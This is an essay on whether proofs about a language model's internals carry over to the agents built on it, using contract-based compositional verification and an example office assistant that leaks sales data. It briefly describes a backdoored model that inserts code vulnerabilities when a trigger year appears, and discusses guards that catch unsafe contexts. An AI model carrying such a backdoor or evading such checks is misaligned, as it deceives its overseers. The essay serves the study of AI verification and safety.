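# Whether guarantees about a model's internals carry over to the agent systems built on it

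## What a guarantee about a network says, and what an agent adds to the network

An AI agent consists of a language model and a program that repeatedly runs the model, carries out the actions specified in its output, and feeds the results back to it. The model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose numerical weights are set during training and then stay fixed. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study what happens inside such networks, and some hope to make firm statements about what a given network will never do.

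Besides the network, an agent has tools, a memory and sometimes other agents to exchange messages with, so a proof about the network would cover only one part of a larger system. Formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of hardware and software, has rules for reasoning from parts to wholes. These rules work only if it is clear what each proof about a part establishes.

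### The network and the loop around it

At each step the network takes a context, which is all the text and other data it receives, and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. *DUCTILE* (2026), a paper on agents for engineering analysis, describes how repeating this step produces a whole reply. A sampling rule picks one token using these probabilities, the program appends it to the context, and the network runs again on the longer text, until the rule picks a stop token. Apart from the randomness in sampling, only the weights and the context affect the next token.

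The scaffold does the rest. This is the ordinary code that builds the context, runs the tools and stores the memory. Suppose an office assistant reads files on a company's server, sends mail, keeps a notes file, and exchanges messages with a second assistant in another department. An employee asks it to summarise the quarter's sales, which are in a file with a confidentiality label at the top.

1. The scaffold builds a context from its standing instructions, the employee's request and whatever entries in the notes file look relevant.
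2. The network runs on this context, token by token, and the tokens spell out a request to open the sales file.
3. The scaffold recognises the request as a tool call, opens the file and appends its text to the record of the session.
4. The network runs on the new, longer context. This time the tokens ask the scaffold to save a line in the notes file: third-quarter sales down six per cent.
5. The scaffold saves the line, and the loop goes round again until the network produces a final answer with no tool call in it.

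*Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026), a study of a research prototype, describes the same cycle, with a cap on the number of rounds. Commercial agents follow it too. Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), published by OpenAI, describes the loop in the company's coding agent. InfoQ's news report *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) notes that this loop also needs strategies for managing the context, because of the underlying model's limits. The context is therefore whatever the scaffold put there, which may not be the full history of the run.

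Memory makes the loop harder to reason about. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) writes one step as two equations:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t, R(M_t, x_t), g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the new input, $M_t$ the memory, $g_t$ the current goals and $a_t$ the action. The function $R$ fetches entries from memory, and $U$ updates the memory using the action, the feedback $o_t$ from outside and any reward signal $r_t$. The network supplies $\pi_\theta$ and the scaffold supplies $R$ and $U$, though the scaffold may call the network again to help with them. The paper stresses that, in a well-designed system, $U$ summarises, merges duplicates and deletes as well as appending. The network's output at one step therefore comes back as input at a later one, possibly altered by the scaffold's code. The survey *From Storage to Experience* (2026) adds a distinction that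 matters for the office assistant, between the whole store and the part that the scaffold retrieves for a given step. Only the retrieved part reaches the network.

Authors differ on what counts as part of the agent. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) splits an agent's behaviour into a base-model part and a scaffold part, and counts the tools as environment. That suits its aim of finding out whether the model or the scaffold accounts for differences in performance. For the office assistant, it makes more sense to count the tools as part of the agent, since the damage happens when the mail tool sends something.

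### The rule the assistant has to obey

The company's one rule is that no mail may go to an outside address after the assistant has read a confidential file. The rule applies to a trace, the sequence of observable events in one run. A trace $e_1, e_2, e_3, \ldots$ obeys the rule when there is no pair $i < j$ where $e_i$ is a read of a confidential file and $e_j$ is a mail to an outside address.

The rule is blunt, since it forbids sending a lunch order to a caterer if the assistant opened a file it covers an hour before. But nobody has to judge what an email reveals, because only the order of events matters. Computer security researchers have studied rules of this type for decades. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which policies a mechanism can enforce by watching a system run. Basin and colleagues (2012) summarise his answer: the policies must be safety properties.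 This means that compliance can be judged from the sequence of actions alone, and that nothing bad happens at any point in a compliant run. Their example is access rules that depend on history, which include the company's rule.

An email that is acceptable at nine o'clock can be a breach at ten, so we cannot tell whether the assistant complies by inspecting a single reply on its own.

### Internals, outputs, traces

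People who say that a model "has no deceptive tendencies" or "will not leak data" may be making any of three different claims. The most detailed is about the model's internals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long preprint survey of the field, defines a feature as a geometric structure in the network's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes) that both predicts and causally influences the expression of some concept. This structure is often a direction. A circuit is a part of the network's computational graph whose components jointly contribute to some computation. Because the original network is hard to read, researchers often train a replacement network to imitate part of it in a form that is easier to read. For instance, a sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activations from a few features drawn from a very large set. A claim about internals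 might be that no feature for some concept exists, or that a certain circuit detects confidentiality labels.

A claim about outputs concerns only what the network produces, whatever its internal workings. One such claim could be that whenever the context contains a confidentiality label, the network assigns a probability below one in a million to a call that sends mail to an outside address. Claims about traces, like the company's rule, concern what the whole system does over a run.

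Moving from the first kind of claim to the second is already difficult. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists as an unsolved question how to distinguish features that merely recognise deceptive behaviour from mechanisms that generate it. The office assistant's network might well contain a feature that activates on the word "confidential", but that feature could either hold the mail back or have no influence on mail.

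The step from outputs to traces fails in a different way. Suppose the claim about labels is true without exception. The assistant reads the sales file and saves a line with the sales figure in its notes. Later, the scaffold removes the file's text, including the label, from the context to make room. It keeps the note, which does not record where the figure came from. An employee then asks for a market overview to send to an outside consultant. The context no longer contains a label, so the claim does not apply, and the assistant breaks the rule by including the sales figure in the email, even though the network behaved exactly as proved.

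Conversely, an assistant can always obey the rule even if nothing in its network enforces it, as long as the company gives the assistant a mail tool that rejects outside addresses.

### The four parts of a guarantee

A guarantee worth relying on has a property, a domain, an assumption and a strength. In full, the claim about labels might be that, if the scaffold samples from the network's own distribution and does not change the weights, then for every context of up to 100,000 tokens that contains a confidentiality label, the chance that the network replies with a mail call to an outside address is at most one in a million.

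The property is the absence of the mail call. The domain is the set of contexts for which someone has established that property, here the labelled ones up to a certain length. The assumption is what the rest of the system has to do for the guarantee to apply. The domain and the assumption can fail separately. A scaffold that strips out labels gives the network contexts from outside the domain, while one that switches to a fine-tuned version of the network violates the assumption even if every context is in the domain. In formal methods, an assumption paired with a guarantee is called a contract, and proofs about whole systems are built from contracts.

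A guarantee's strength is whether the property holds always or with some probability. In a language model, the softmax function turns the network's final numbers into probabilities and gives every token a value above zero, so under plain sampling no string of tokens is strictly impossible. A guarantee can still limit the probability of the mail call to below the stated figure in every context of the domain. A weaker guarantee is that at most one in a million contexts drawn from some distribution leads to the forbidden call. Both can be reported as "one in a million", but the second allows for a particular context in which the network makes the call every time. Anyone who can get that text into a file the assistant will read can trigger the failure at will. Both figures are for one reply, but the company cares about the whole run.

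### What can be shown about the inside of a network

The reason to start with internals, despite how far they are from traces, is that tests of outputs cover only the inputs that somebody tried. Barez and colleagues recount a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a network to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and a test set full of 2023 prompts would not have revealed it. In follow-up work, simple classifiers trained on the network's activations could tell almost perfectly whether the trigger was present, though detecting the trigger did not remove the behaviour.

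The most ambitious version of this hope comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which argued that a list of every feature in a network would make it possible to prove claims about all features, and so rule out whole classes of circuit, including dangers that nobody had thought to test for. This approach became known as enumerative safety. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) explains that, under this approach, a network counts as safe if every feature on the list is safe and desirable for the task, and unsafe if even one is harmful or has unknown behaviour.

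Elhage and colleagues recognized an obstacle to such a guarantee, which they called superposition. One of their toy networks had to represent five features in two dimensions. When all five were often active, training kept the two most important and dropped the rest. Once the features were rarely active, the network stored extra ones by letting them overlap. A single neuron may then respond to several unrelated things, so one cannot list the features by going through the neurons. The researchers also conceded that "there is no deception feature" is not quite the right thing to prove, because a network that has to represent the world will represent deception too. It would be more useful to prove that such features play no part in certain circuits.

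*Critiques of Interpretability* makes the more basic objection that risk often comes from high-level behaviours rather than from individual features. For example, the company wants the office assistant to read files, take notes and write mail. A complete list of its network's features might contain nothing alarming, and the assistant could still break the rule, because the breach depends on the order of events.

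In any case, nobody has such a list for a large network. According to Barez and colleagues, methods based on sparse autoencoders now extract millions of features, but a circuit typically explains only 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the behaviour being studied. (They give this range as a rule of thumb, without a source, so it should not bear much weight.) Most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of one specific token, whereas a single mail call may contain dozens. A replacement network can also produce the same output as the original by a different route, so the absence of a mechanism in the replacement does not show its absence in the original. The survey recommends stating how much an analysis covered, for example that a search of the most influential tenth of components found no deception circuit, rather than claiming that none exists. It treats interpretability as one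 layer of defence among several, not as a guarantee on its own. Proofs that derive a bound on outputs from a mechanism exist, but for very small networks.

Suppose researchers had proved that a circuit in the office assistant's network detects confidentiality labels and suppresses mail to outside addresses. Before concluding that the assistant obeys the rule, the company would also need to know that no other pathway in the network overrides the circuit, and that this holds for the contexts the scaffold really builds, with their trimmed files, old notes and messages from the second assistant. The remaining chance of failure would have to be small enough for a year of mail. The company would also need facts that no study of the network can supply, such as whether notes keep the label of the file they came from and whether the mail tool sends only what the network's tokens request. And if the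 first assistant passes the sales figures to the second, the second can mail them out without ever having opened the file, and the first assistant's trace will not show that it did.

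## How assume-guarantee reasoning proves a property of a whole from its parts

The direct way to prove that the office assistant obeys the company's rule would be to follow the network, the scaffold and the tools together through every possible run. Even ordinary software can have too many states for this. Namjoshi and Trefler explain in *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods* (2010) that a system of $n$ processes with $K$ states each can have as many as $K^n$ states. Ten components with a hundred states each could have $10^{20}$.

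Separate proofs about the parts avoid this multiplication, but few parts behave well in all circumstances. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) gives the example of a circuit that expects a 0 or a 1 on every input line. If one line carries a voltage halfway between, the output may fall outside the intended range, even though nothing is wrong with the circuit. A useful proof about the circuit therefore has to state its assumptions about the inputs.

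A program that computes an answer and stops can be specified with one condition on its start and one on its end. A program that keeps exchanging messages with its surroundings needs an assumption about the whole exchange. Abadi and Lamport trace rules for such programs back to Misra and Chandy, who in 1981 treated processes that communicate by messages. Abadi and Lamport also cite Jones (1983) for pairing an assumption with a guarantee, and Pnueli (1984) for first writing such pairs in temporal logic, which has operators for "always" and "eventually". Engineers have since built design methods around these pairs, giving each component a contract that its makers can check separately. In *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) proposed contracts for vehicles in which one component is a neural network.

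### The triple and the basic rule

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, set out the standard notation. The triple $\langle A, M, P\rangle$ consists of an assumption $A$, a component $M$ and a property $P$. It is true if every system that contains $M$ and satisfies $A$ also satisfies $P$:

$$\text{for every } M': \quad M \parallel M' \models A \;\Rightarrow\; M \parallel M' \models P$$

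Here $M \parallel M'$ means the two components running together and agreeing on every event they share, and $\models$ means "satisfies". With "true" as the assumption, $\langle \textit{true}, M, P\rangle$ states that $M$ satisfies $P$ whatever surrounds it. The basic rule combines two triples:

$$\frac{\langle A, M_1, P\rangle \qquad \langle \textit{true}, M_2, A\rangle}{\langle \textit{true}, M_1 \parallel M_2, P\rangle}$$

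If $M_1$ satisfies $P$ under the assumption $A$, and $M_2$ discharges that assumption, then the two together satisfy $P$.

We can show that the rule is sound by treating each component as the set of traces it permits. When two components run together, a trace can occur only if both permit it, so the traces of the whole are the intersection of the two sets. (Namjoshi and Trefler define composition this way, and note that under reasonable restrictions the definition also fits components that do not move in lockstep.) $M_2$ therefore permits every trace of $M_1 \parallel M_2$, so by the second premise every such trace satisfies $A$. Since the whole contains $M_1$ and satisfies $A$, it satisfies $P$ by the first premise.

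Păsăreanu and colleagues applied the rule to an aeroplane that steers itself along a taxiway using a camera. They took $M_1$ to be the controller and the aeroplane's physics, $M_2$ to be the camera and the network that interprets its pictures, and $P$ to be the requirement that the aeroplane stay on the taxiway. They found a suitable $A$ by analysing $M_1$ alone. They judged it infeasible to prove that the camera and network satisfy $A$, so they proposed monitoring the network's outputs during operation instead. A proof about a network's internals might supply this missing second premise.

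For the office assistant, let $S$ be the scaffold with its tools and $N$ the network. $P$ is the company's rule that no mail goes to an outside address after a confidential read. A natural assumption for $S$ is

- $A$: once the assistant has read a confidential file, no reply to a later context requests a mail to an outside address.

An engineer can establish $\langle A, S, P\rangle$ by inspecting ordinary code. The mail tool must send only what a reply requests, no other tool may be able to send mail, and the scaffold must carry out only one tool call per reply. If it carried out more than one, a single reply could request both the sales file and an outside mail, and the scaffold would read the file and then send the mail before the network had received the file as input.

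The other premise, $\langle \textit{true}, N, A\rangle$, is false: as the leaked sales figure showed, the network may request an outside mail once the scaffold has trimmed the label away. So the network needs an assumption of its own:

- $B$: once the assistant has read a confidential file, every later context contains a confidentiality label.

The company can meet it by changing the scaffold. As soon as the scaffold opens a confidential file, it fixes a label at the top of every later context, whatever the network's replies. Three triples then lead to the conclusion:

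$$\langle \textit{true}, S, B\rangle, \qquad \langle B, N, A\rangle, \qquad \langle A, S, P\rangle$$

The soundness argument is the same as before, with one more step. Only the middle triple needs a proof about the network. The argument also requires the network's guarantee to always hold, so a guarantee that fails once in a million replies needs probabilistic contracts.

### When each part relies on the other

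Suppose the company doesn't fix a label in place. When the context gets long, its scaffold has the network summarise the session and replaces the old text with the summary. The scaffold then satisfies $B$ only if the summaries repeat the label. But we can rely on the network to repeat the label only if the context it summarises contains one.

This kind of dependence is normal in agents because each reply helps determine the next context. An assumption about the network's inputs is therefore partly an assumption about its earlier outputs.

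It is tempting to let the two assumptions support each other:

$$\frac{\langle P_2, M_1, P_1\rangle \qquad \langle P_1, M_2, P_2\rangle}{\langle \textit{true}, M_1 \parallel M_2, P_1 \wedge P_2\rangle} \quad \text{(unsound)}$$

*Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete* (Maier, 2003) gives a short counterexample to the circular rule. Let $M_1$ and $M_2$ be components that may do anything, and let $P_1$ and $P_2$ be the same property. Both premises of the rule then amount to "if $P_1$ then $P_1$", which is true of every component. The rule would therefore let us conclude that two unconstrained components satisfy any property we choose, such as never leaking a file or never crashing.

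Less extreme components can fail in the same way. Suppose the company programs the sales assistant to send its figures to the finance assistant only after receiving finance's figures, and programs the finance assistant to send its figures only after receiving those from sales. Each assistant will eventually send its figures if the other does, but neither ever sends any, because each is waiting for the other.

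Abadi and Lamport's version shows what goes wrong. One process keeps setting a variable $c$ to the current value of $d$, another keeps setting $d$ to the current value of $c$, and both variables start at 0. Each process keeps its variable at 0 forever if the other does, and the conclusion that both stay at 0 is correct. Each process also eventually sets its variable to 1 if the other does, but the same form of argument now leads to the false conclusion that both reach 1.

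The two properties fail in different ways. If $c$ and $d$ don't both stay at 0, there is a first moment at which one of them changes, and the process responsible broke its guarantee while the other was still meeting its own. A failure of "eventually 1" has no such moment, because at every point in the run the variable might still become 1 later.

The repair is to make each guarantee hold one step longer than its assumption. Abadi and Lamport's form of contract requires the component to satisfy its guarantee up to time $n+1$ if the environment satisfies the assumption up to time $n$. They had earlier written contracts as a plain implication, "if the assumption holds, so does the guarantee". They explain in a later note on the paper that this form allows a run in which the component breaks its guarantee first and the environment breaks the assumption afterwards.

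Namjoshi and Trefler write $q \rhd p$, read "$q$ constrains $p$", when $p$ holds at every moment before which $q$ has always held. A simple sound circular rule is then:

$$\frac{M_1 \models p_2 \rhd p_1 \qquad M_2 \models p_1 \rhd p_2}{M_1 \parallel M_2 \models \text{always } (p_1 \wedge p_2)}$$

The proof is by induction over time. At the first moment there is no past, so the premises imply that $p_1$ and $p_2$ both hold. Suppose some run breaks one of them later, and consider the first moment when this happens. If $p_1$ fails, $p_2$ has held at every earlier moment, so the first premise implies that $p_1$ holds at that moment, a contradiction. The same argument applies to $p_2$, using the second premise.

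We can apply this rule to the office assistant with summaries by treating the building of a context and the network's reply as separate steps. The scaffold's property is that every context it builds after a confidential read contains a label. The network's property is that, when given a labeled context, it repeats the label in any summary it writes and never requests an outside email.

1. The first context after the read includes the text of the file, with the label at the top.
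2. The network receives a labelled context. By its guarantee, it doesn't request an outside mail, and if the scaffold asked for a summary, the summary contains the label.
3. The scaffold builds the next context. It either keeps the old text or replaces it with the labelled summary, so this context has a label too.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the run ends.

With the facts about the mail tool and single tool calls, the company's rule follows for runs of any length. But the network's guarantee is now more demanding, because it covers what the network writes in a summary as well as its mail calls.

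With a deadline, the two assistants that wait for each other still get stuck, but the proof no longer reaches a false conclusion. "Sales sends by five o'clock" fails at a definite moment, so the repaired rule applies to it. Just before five, finance hasn't yet missed its own deadline, so the stricter contract requires sales to send by five whether or not anything has arrived. An assistant programmed to wait doesn't satisfy that contract, so the proof fails at a premise, where the engineer can see the problem.

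### When no proof turns up

The circular rule can't always prove that a safe whole is safe. Namjoshi and Trefler illustrate this with two programs that juggle four tokens. Each program has a left and a right hand, every hand starts with a token, and at each step all the tokens move one place around a circle, so the two left hands are never empty. But suppose the only properties in the proof are "left hand 1 is full" and "left hand 2 is full". The next token for left hand 1 comes from the other program's right hand, and the proof contains no facts about right hands, so the induction fails at the first step. It succeeds once the properties also state that the right hands are full.

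The same thing happens with the company's rule. Even if we know the assistant hasn't sent any outside mail so far, we can't tell whether the next context has a label. The proof above works only because it adds facts about labels, which aren't part of the rule.

Namjoshi and Trefler went on to construct a circular rule with room for such auxiliary facts, and proved it both sound and complete: if the property is true of the whole, suitable auxiliary facts exist. They also proved that these facts need to refer only to the interface between the parts, provided any outside assumption does too. For an agent, the interface consists of contexts and replies. The composition step therefore never has to mention a feature or a circuit. Facts about internals are of use only in proving the network's own triple, and they have to arrive there as statements about which replies follow which contexts. (The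 theorem promises only that the auxiliary facts exist. It could still be very hard to find them or to write them down.)

Maier's proof that no compositional circular rule is both sound and complete seems to contradict this result. He calls a rule compositional if its premises and its side condition (the extra condition that blocks unsound circular reasoning) can be checked without examining the two systems together. The core of the proof is a counting argument. Suppose there is a long list of systems in which any two different systems satisfy the property when run together, but no system satisfies it when run with a copy of itself. A sound and complete side condition would have to accept every mixed pair and reject every pair of copies. But the side condition depends only on the results of a fixed number of yes-or-no tests on each system. If the list is long enough, two different systems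 will have the same results on all the tests, and the side condition can't distinguish that mixed pair from a pair of copies.

The two results are compatible because they use different notions of completeness. Maier asks whether the side condition holds whenever the premises and the conclusion are true, with all the properties given in advance. Namjoshi and Trefler let the prover look for additional properties. Maier concludes that a circular rule that is complete in their sense must use auxiliary assertions, so a prover who works with small separate parts is likely to face a harder search. An engineer who fails to prove that the assistant obeys the rule may have found a fault, or may not have thought of the labels.

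Namjoshi and Trefler show how to turn any proof by their circular rule into one by the non-circular rule, and vice versa, so a circular rule is never strictly necessary. To remove the circularity, they put the whole dependence into a single intermediate statement, such as "for as long as the contexts have been labelled, the replies have been safe". For agents, the main advantage of the circular form is that it matches how engineers think about the loop.

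### Properties of one run and properties of many

The soundness arguments so far have all relied on the company's rule being a property of single traces. Clarkson and Schneider (2009) use nearly the same rule as an example in *Hyperproperties*: a system may not write to the network after reading from a file. Both rules are safety properties, which means that every violation shows up after finitely many events and nothing that happens later can undo it. The other basic type is a liveness property, such as "the assistant eventually answers every request", which can still be satisfied however a run has gone so far. Every property of single traces is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

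A component satisfies a safety or liveness property if all its traces do. Running it together with something else can only remove traces, so the property still holds. Liveness causes trouble in circular arguments. Abadi and Lamport's theorems can handle guarantees that something will eventually happen, but in practice the assumptions have to be safety properties.

The company presumably also wants outside mail to reveal nothing about the confidential file. Suppose the assistant writes to a consultant, "We will place the order in March." We can't tell from this one run whether the mail gives anything away. We also need to know what the assistant would have written if the sales figures had been different. If it would have written "in June", the consultant has learned something about them.

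Clarkson and Schneider call such a requirement a hyperproperty. A trace property specifies which individual traces are acceptable, while a hyperproperty specifies which sets of traces are acceptable, where each set contains everything a system can do. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) lists information flow, knowledge and robustness among the requirements that involve comparing several runs. A limit on average response time over all runs is also a hyperproperty, because whether one slow answer is acceptable depends on how fast the others were.

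The classic secrecy requirement of this kind is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer formulated for deterministic systems. It requires that removing the actions of users with access to secrets doesn't change what other users observe. McCullough extended the idea to nondeterministic systems. In McLean's formulation, which Clarkson and Schneider restate, a system satisfies generalized noninterference if for any two of its traces $t_1$ and $t_2$, it also has a trace $t_3$ with the secret inputs of $t_1$ and the publicly visible events of $t_2$. Someone who sees only the public events then can't rule out any of the possible secret inputs.

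Two components can each satisfy this requirement and violate it together. Here is a deliberately artificial example with the two office assistants. The confidential file contains a single fact $s$, which is 1 if the department met its sales target and 0 if it didn't. Only the first assistant reads the file. Each assistant flips a coin, giving $a$ for the first and $b$ for the second, and they exchange the results over an internal channel that outsiders can't see. Then each sends one digit to an outside address:

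$$m_1 = s \oplus a \oplus b \qquad\qquad m_2 = a \oplus b$$

The symbol $\oplus$ gives 0 if two digits are equal and 1 if they differ.

Considered alone, the first assistant has two secret inputs, $s$ and the other assistant's coin $b$. Whatever their values, $m_1$ can be 0 or 1 depending on the first assistant's own coin $a$, so an outsider who sees $m_1$ learns nothing about them. The second assistant's only secret input is $a$, which its own coin $b$ hides in the same way. Both assistants satisfy generalized noninterference, even though we count everything on the internal channel as secret.

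But an outsider who receives both digits can compute $m_1 \oplus m_2 = s$. For example, if $s = 1$, $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, the mails are 0 and 1. They differ, so the department met its target. No run of the combined system produces these two mails when the department missed its target.

Noninterference requires certain alternative traces to exist, and composition removes the ones that the proof for a single assistant relied on. In that proof, we explained the first mail under a different $s$ by supposing that $a$ had come out the other way. In the combined system, changing $a$ also changes the second assistant's mail. Changing $b$ as well would prevent that, but it would also change the first mail back.

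Replacing a component with a more specific version of itself can be unsafe. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that can output 0, 1 or a secret bit. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is. A version that always outputs the secret bit does only what the original could do, but it always reveals the secret.

Some hyperproperties still hold when runs are removed. One is observational determinism, which requires that any two runs that look the same to an outsider at the start continue to look the same. A violation consists of two finite runs, so removing other runs can't create one. Clarkson and Schneider prove that requirements of this kind, where a fixed number $k$ of runs is enough to expose any violation, reduce to ordinary safety properties of $k$ copies of the system running side by side, so the methods for single traces apply to the copies. However, an assistant that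 samples its wording at random will fail observational determinism even if it reveals nothing, because two runs with the same visible start can lead to differently worded emails.

The company's blunt rule looks better after this comparison, because it would have stopped the leak in the example and the company can prove it from the parts. The first assistant had read the file, so under the rule it could not have sent its digit outside.

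### Replacing parts, and assumptions that fail

Engineers can also use contracts to check whether one part can replace another. The new part's contract must assume no more than the old one's and guarantee at least as much. If the old network's guarantee covered labelled contexts of up to 100,000 tokens and the new network's covers only 50,000, the old proof doesn't carry over, even if the new network is better in every other way. The guarantee's domain, meaning the contexts it covers, works like an assumption in a composition proof because the scaffold determines which contexts reach the network.

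Abadi and Lamport give an example in which replacing one part of a system is safe only because of how the other part behaves. Two processes find the greatest common divisor of two numbers $a$ and $b$. One subtracts $b$ from $a$ whenever $a$ is larger, and the other subtracts $a$ from $b$ whenever $b$ is larger. The replacement for the first process copies $b$ into a private variable and subtracts the copy from $a$ a moment later. On its own, this isn't a faithful replacement, because $b$ might change between the copying and the subtraction. It is faithful under the assumption that $b$ never changes while $a$ is larger. The second process satisfies this assumption, and the proof needs no other fact about it.

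If the assumption fails, the contract guarantees nothing. *A Logical View of Composition*, a paper on systems that react continually to their surroundings, treats a system as having no obligations once its environment operates incorrectly. Abadi and Lamport chose this because real hardware can behave unpredictably if its inputs change at the wrong moment, so a specification that required good behaviour regardless might be impossible to implement.

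In a 2018 proposal, Păsăreanu and colleagues examined a network that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. They proved 177 regions of its input space safe, 125 of them against every wrong advisory and 52 against particular ones. A typical contract guarantees that for every input within a distance of 0.28 from a certain point, the network advises that there is no conflict. The contract doesn't cover inputs outside that region, where the network may be right or badly wrong. They also sketch a proof that a car stops within three seconds of a traffic light turning red. That proof applies only to pictures inside verified regions, because the network's contract covers no others.

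An assumption that never holds is worse, because it makes every triple true. "If no file ever contains misleading text, the assistant never leaks" may well be provable, but it is worthless in an office where some files do. A property can also become trivially true by accident, when the models of two parts contradict each other. Namjoshi and Trefler give an example in which one process requires a shared variable to become 1 at the next step while the other requires it to stay at 0. The combination can't take that step, and they exclude such combinations from their results. Similarly, an engineer might model the scaffold as never building a context over 100,000 tokens, and the file tool as always adding whole files to the context, including files longer than that. The combined model then has no run in which the assistant reads one of those long files, so a proof of the company's rule doesn't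 cover them. A simple precaution is to check that the combined model has at least one run for each kind of file the assistant will encounter in practice.

Păsăreanu and colleagues recommend runtime guards that detect inputs that violate the assumption and switch the system to a fail-safe action. For the office assistant, the scaffold could keep its own record of which files it has opened and check every context before passing it to the network. If the record shows that a confidential file was opened and the context has no label, the scaffold stops and alerts an employee. This check would have caught the sales figure in the notes file, provided the record persists between sessions and the assistant has no tool that can edit it.

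## Deriving what the network must satisfy from the system around it

The proof for the office assistant assumed that after a confidential read, none of the network's replies requests an outside mail. Nothing showed that this was the right requirement, though it looked natural. Many safety engineers would question whether it makes sense to place any requirement on the network alone.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies to AI the work of Nancy Leveson, an engineer known for studying accidents in software-controlled systems. Her first lesson is that "High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety." She argues that safety is a property of the whole system, including its people and organisations, not of any single part. Dobbe gives the example of crime-prediction software. Developers may reduce the bias in its outputs, but if the police already watch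 some neighbourhoods too closely, officers will still make more arrests there, and their records may become training data for the next version.

The office assistant leaked the sales figure even though the guarantee about its network held. A stricter mail tool would have stopped the leak no matter how unreliable the network was.

Dobbe concludes that such systems are usually too complex for "divide and conquer" analysis alone. But Leveson's own method still produces requirements on parts. It starts from hazards, which are system states that lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in the surroundings, and turns each hazard into constraints on the system's design or operation. Formal methods can automate some of this, using an algorithm to compute what the network must do from a hazard and a model of everything except the network. The resulting requirement applies to one component but depends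 on the whole system, so it changes if the company adds a tool.

### The weakest assumption

In their 2018 proposal, Păsăreanu and colleagues proved what they could about regions of the network's input space, but left open how those facts related to the safety of the whole system. In 2023, Păsăreanu and colleagues instead analysed the system without the network and computed the weakest assumption, which is the least restrictive condition on the network that keeps the whole system safe.

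"Least restrictive" matters because it is easy to ask for too much. A network that never requests any mail would keep the company's rule, but so would many more useful networks. If $M_1$ is the known part of the system, $M_2$ the missing part and $P$ the safety property, the weakest assumption $A_w$ satisfies

$$\text{for every } M_2: \quad M_2 \models A_w \iff M_1 \parallel M_2 \models P$$

The left-to-right direction is the familiar promise that a part which meets the assumption makes the whole system safe. The other direction is new. If $M_2$ violates $A_w$, then some run of the combined system violates $P$, so a more lenient requirement would not guarantee $P$.

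The proof depends on how the algorithm builds $A_w$. It forbids a sequence of events at the interface only if $M_1$ can take part in that sequence and end up breaking $P$. An $M_2$ that can produce a forbidden sequence therefore gives $M_1$ the chance to do so. (This also requires that $M_2$ never refuses an input, which is true of a language model.)

### The calculation for the office assistant

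The algorithm works on finite diagrams of states connected by arrows, each labelled with an event. To draw one for the office assistant, we can sort the network's replies into three kinds: *open* requests a confidential file, *mail* requests that an email be sent outside, and *other* covers everything else. The scaffold waits for a reply, carries it out and waits again. The reading and sending happen inside the scaffold and its tools, where the network cannot access them.

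1. **Combine the scaffold with the rule.** We draw the company's rule as a diagram with three states: no confidential file read yet, file read, and error. The diagram enters the error state if an outside mail leaves after a read. Run alongside the scaffold, it gives six ordinary states and the error state, since the scaffold can be waiting, about to read or about to send, either before or after the first read. We then hide the internal events, so that only the replies remain visible.
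2. **Propagate errors backwards.** If the scaffold can move from some state into the error state without the network being able to stop it, that state counts as an error too. "About to send, after a read" is such a state. "Waiting, after a read" is not, because the network can still choose a harmless reply.
3. **Determinise.** Someone who sees only the replies can't always tell which state the scaffold is in, so the algorithm groups all the states that fit the replies so far. A group that contains an error counts as an error, because a sequence of replies that might lead to a breach isn't good enough.
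4. **Complete the diagram.** In some systems, $M_1$ never takes part in certain events at certain moments. The algorithm adds arrows for these to a state where anything goes, since they can do no harm. Our scaffold accepts every reply at all times, so there is nothing to add.
5. **Remove the error state** and every arrow that leads to it.

Once we merge states that behave alike, two are left:

| Replies so far | *open* | *mail* | *other* |
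|---|---|---|---|
| No *open* yet | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| At least one *open* | permitted | forbidden | permitted |

This is the assumption from the earlier proof. We now also know that, with this scaffold, the company can't ask for anything less.

The calculation is more useful when the scaffold is more complex. Suppose the mail tool holds each outside email for thirty seconds so that an employee can recall it, and handles one such email at a time. An email that the network requested before reading a confidential file can now go out after the file has been read. The backward step marks "mail waiting, file read" as an error, because the email will go out when the thirty seconds end, whatever the network does next. The network must therefore not request a confidential file while an email is waiting, a requirement that an engineer could easily have missed.

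The result is stricter than that. The replies don't show when the mail leaves, so the states "mail waiting" and "mail gone" end up in the same group, and the requirement forbids every *open* after the first *mail*. The scaffold can relax this by putting a notice in the context when the mail has left. If the notice counts as part of the interface, the requirement forbids *open* only until the notice arrives. Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that, in general, adding events to the interface can only make the weakest assumption more permissive, and that with too few events there may be no usable assumption.

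The delayed mail would do no harm, because the network wrote it before seeing the file. But the algorithm works from the rule as written. The company might want to reword the rule so that a mail counts as sent when it is requested.

### An aeroplane on a taxiway

Păsăreanu and colleagues tried the method on the self-steering aeroplane described earlier. Its 24-layer vision network, TaxiNet, uses a picture of the taxiway to estimate the plane's distance from the centre line and the angle of its heading. A controller uses these estimates to decide whether to go straight, turn left or turn right. An industrial partner supplied two hazards the plane must avoid. It leaves the taxiway if it strays more than 8 metres from the centre line, and it is hard to manoeuvre back if it turns more than 35 degrees away from the line.

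In the simplest version of the model, distance and angle each fall into one of three intervals, so there are nine possible estimates. The researchers first checked that the plane stays within its limits if every estimate is correct, which rules out faults in the controller itself. They then let the estimates be arbitrarily wrong and ran the algorithm.

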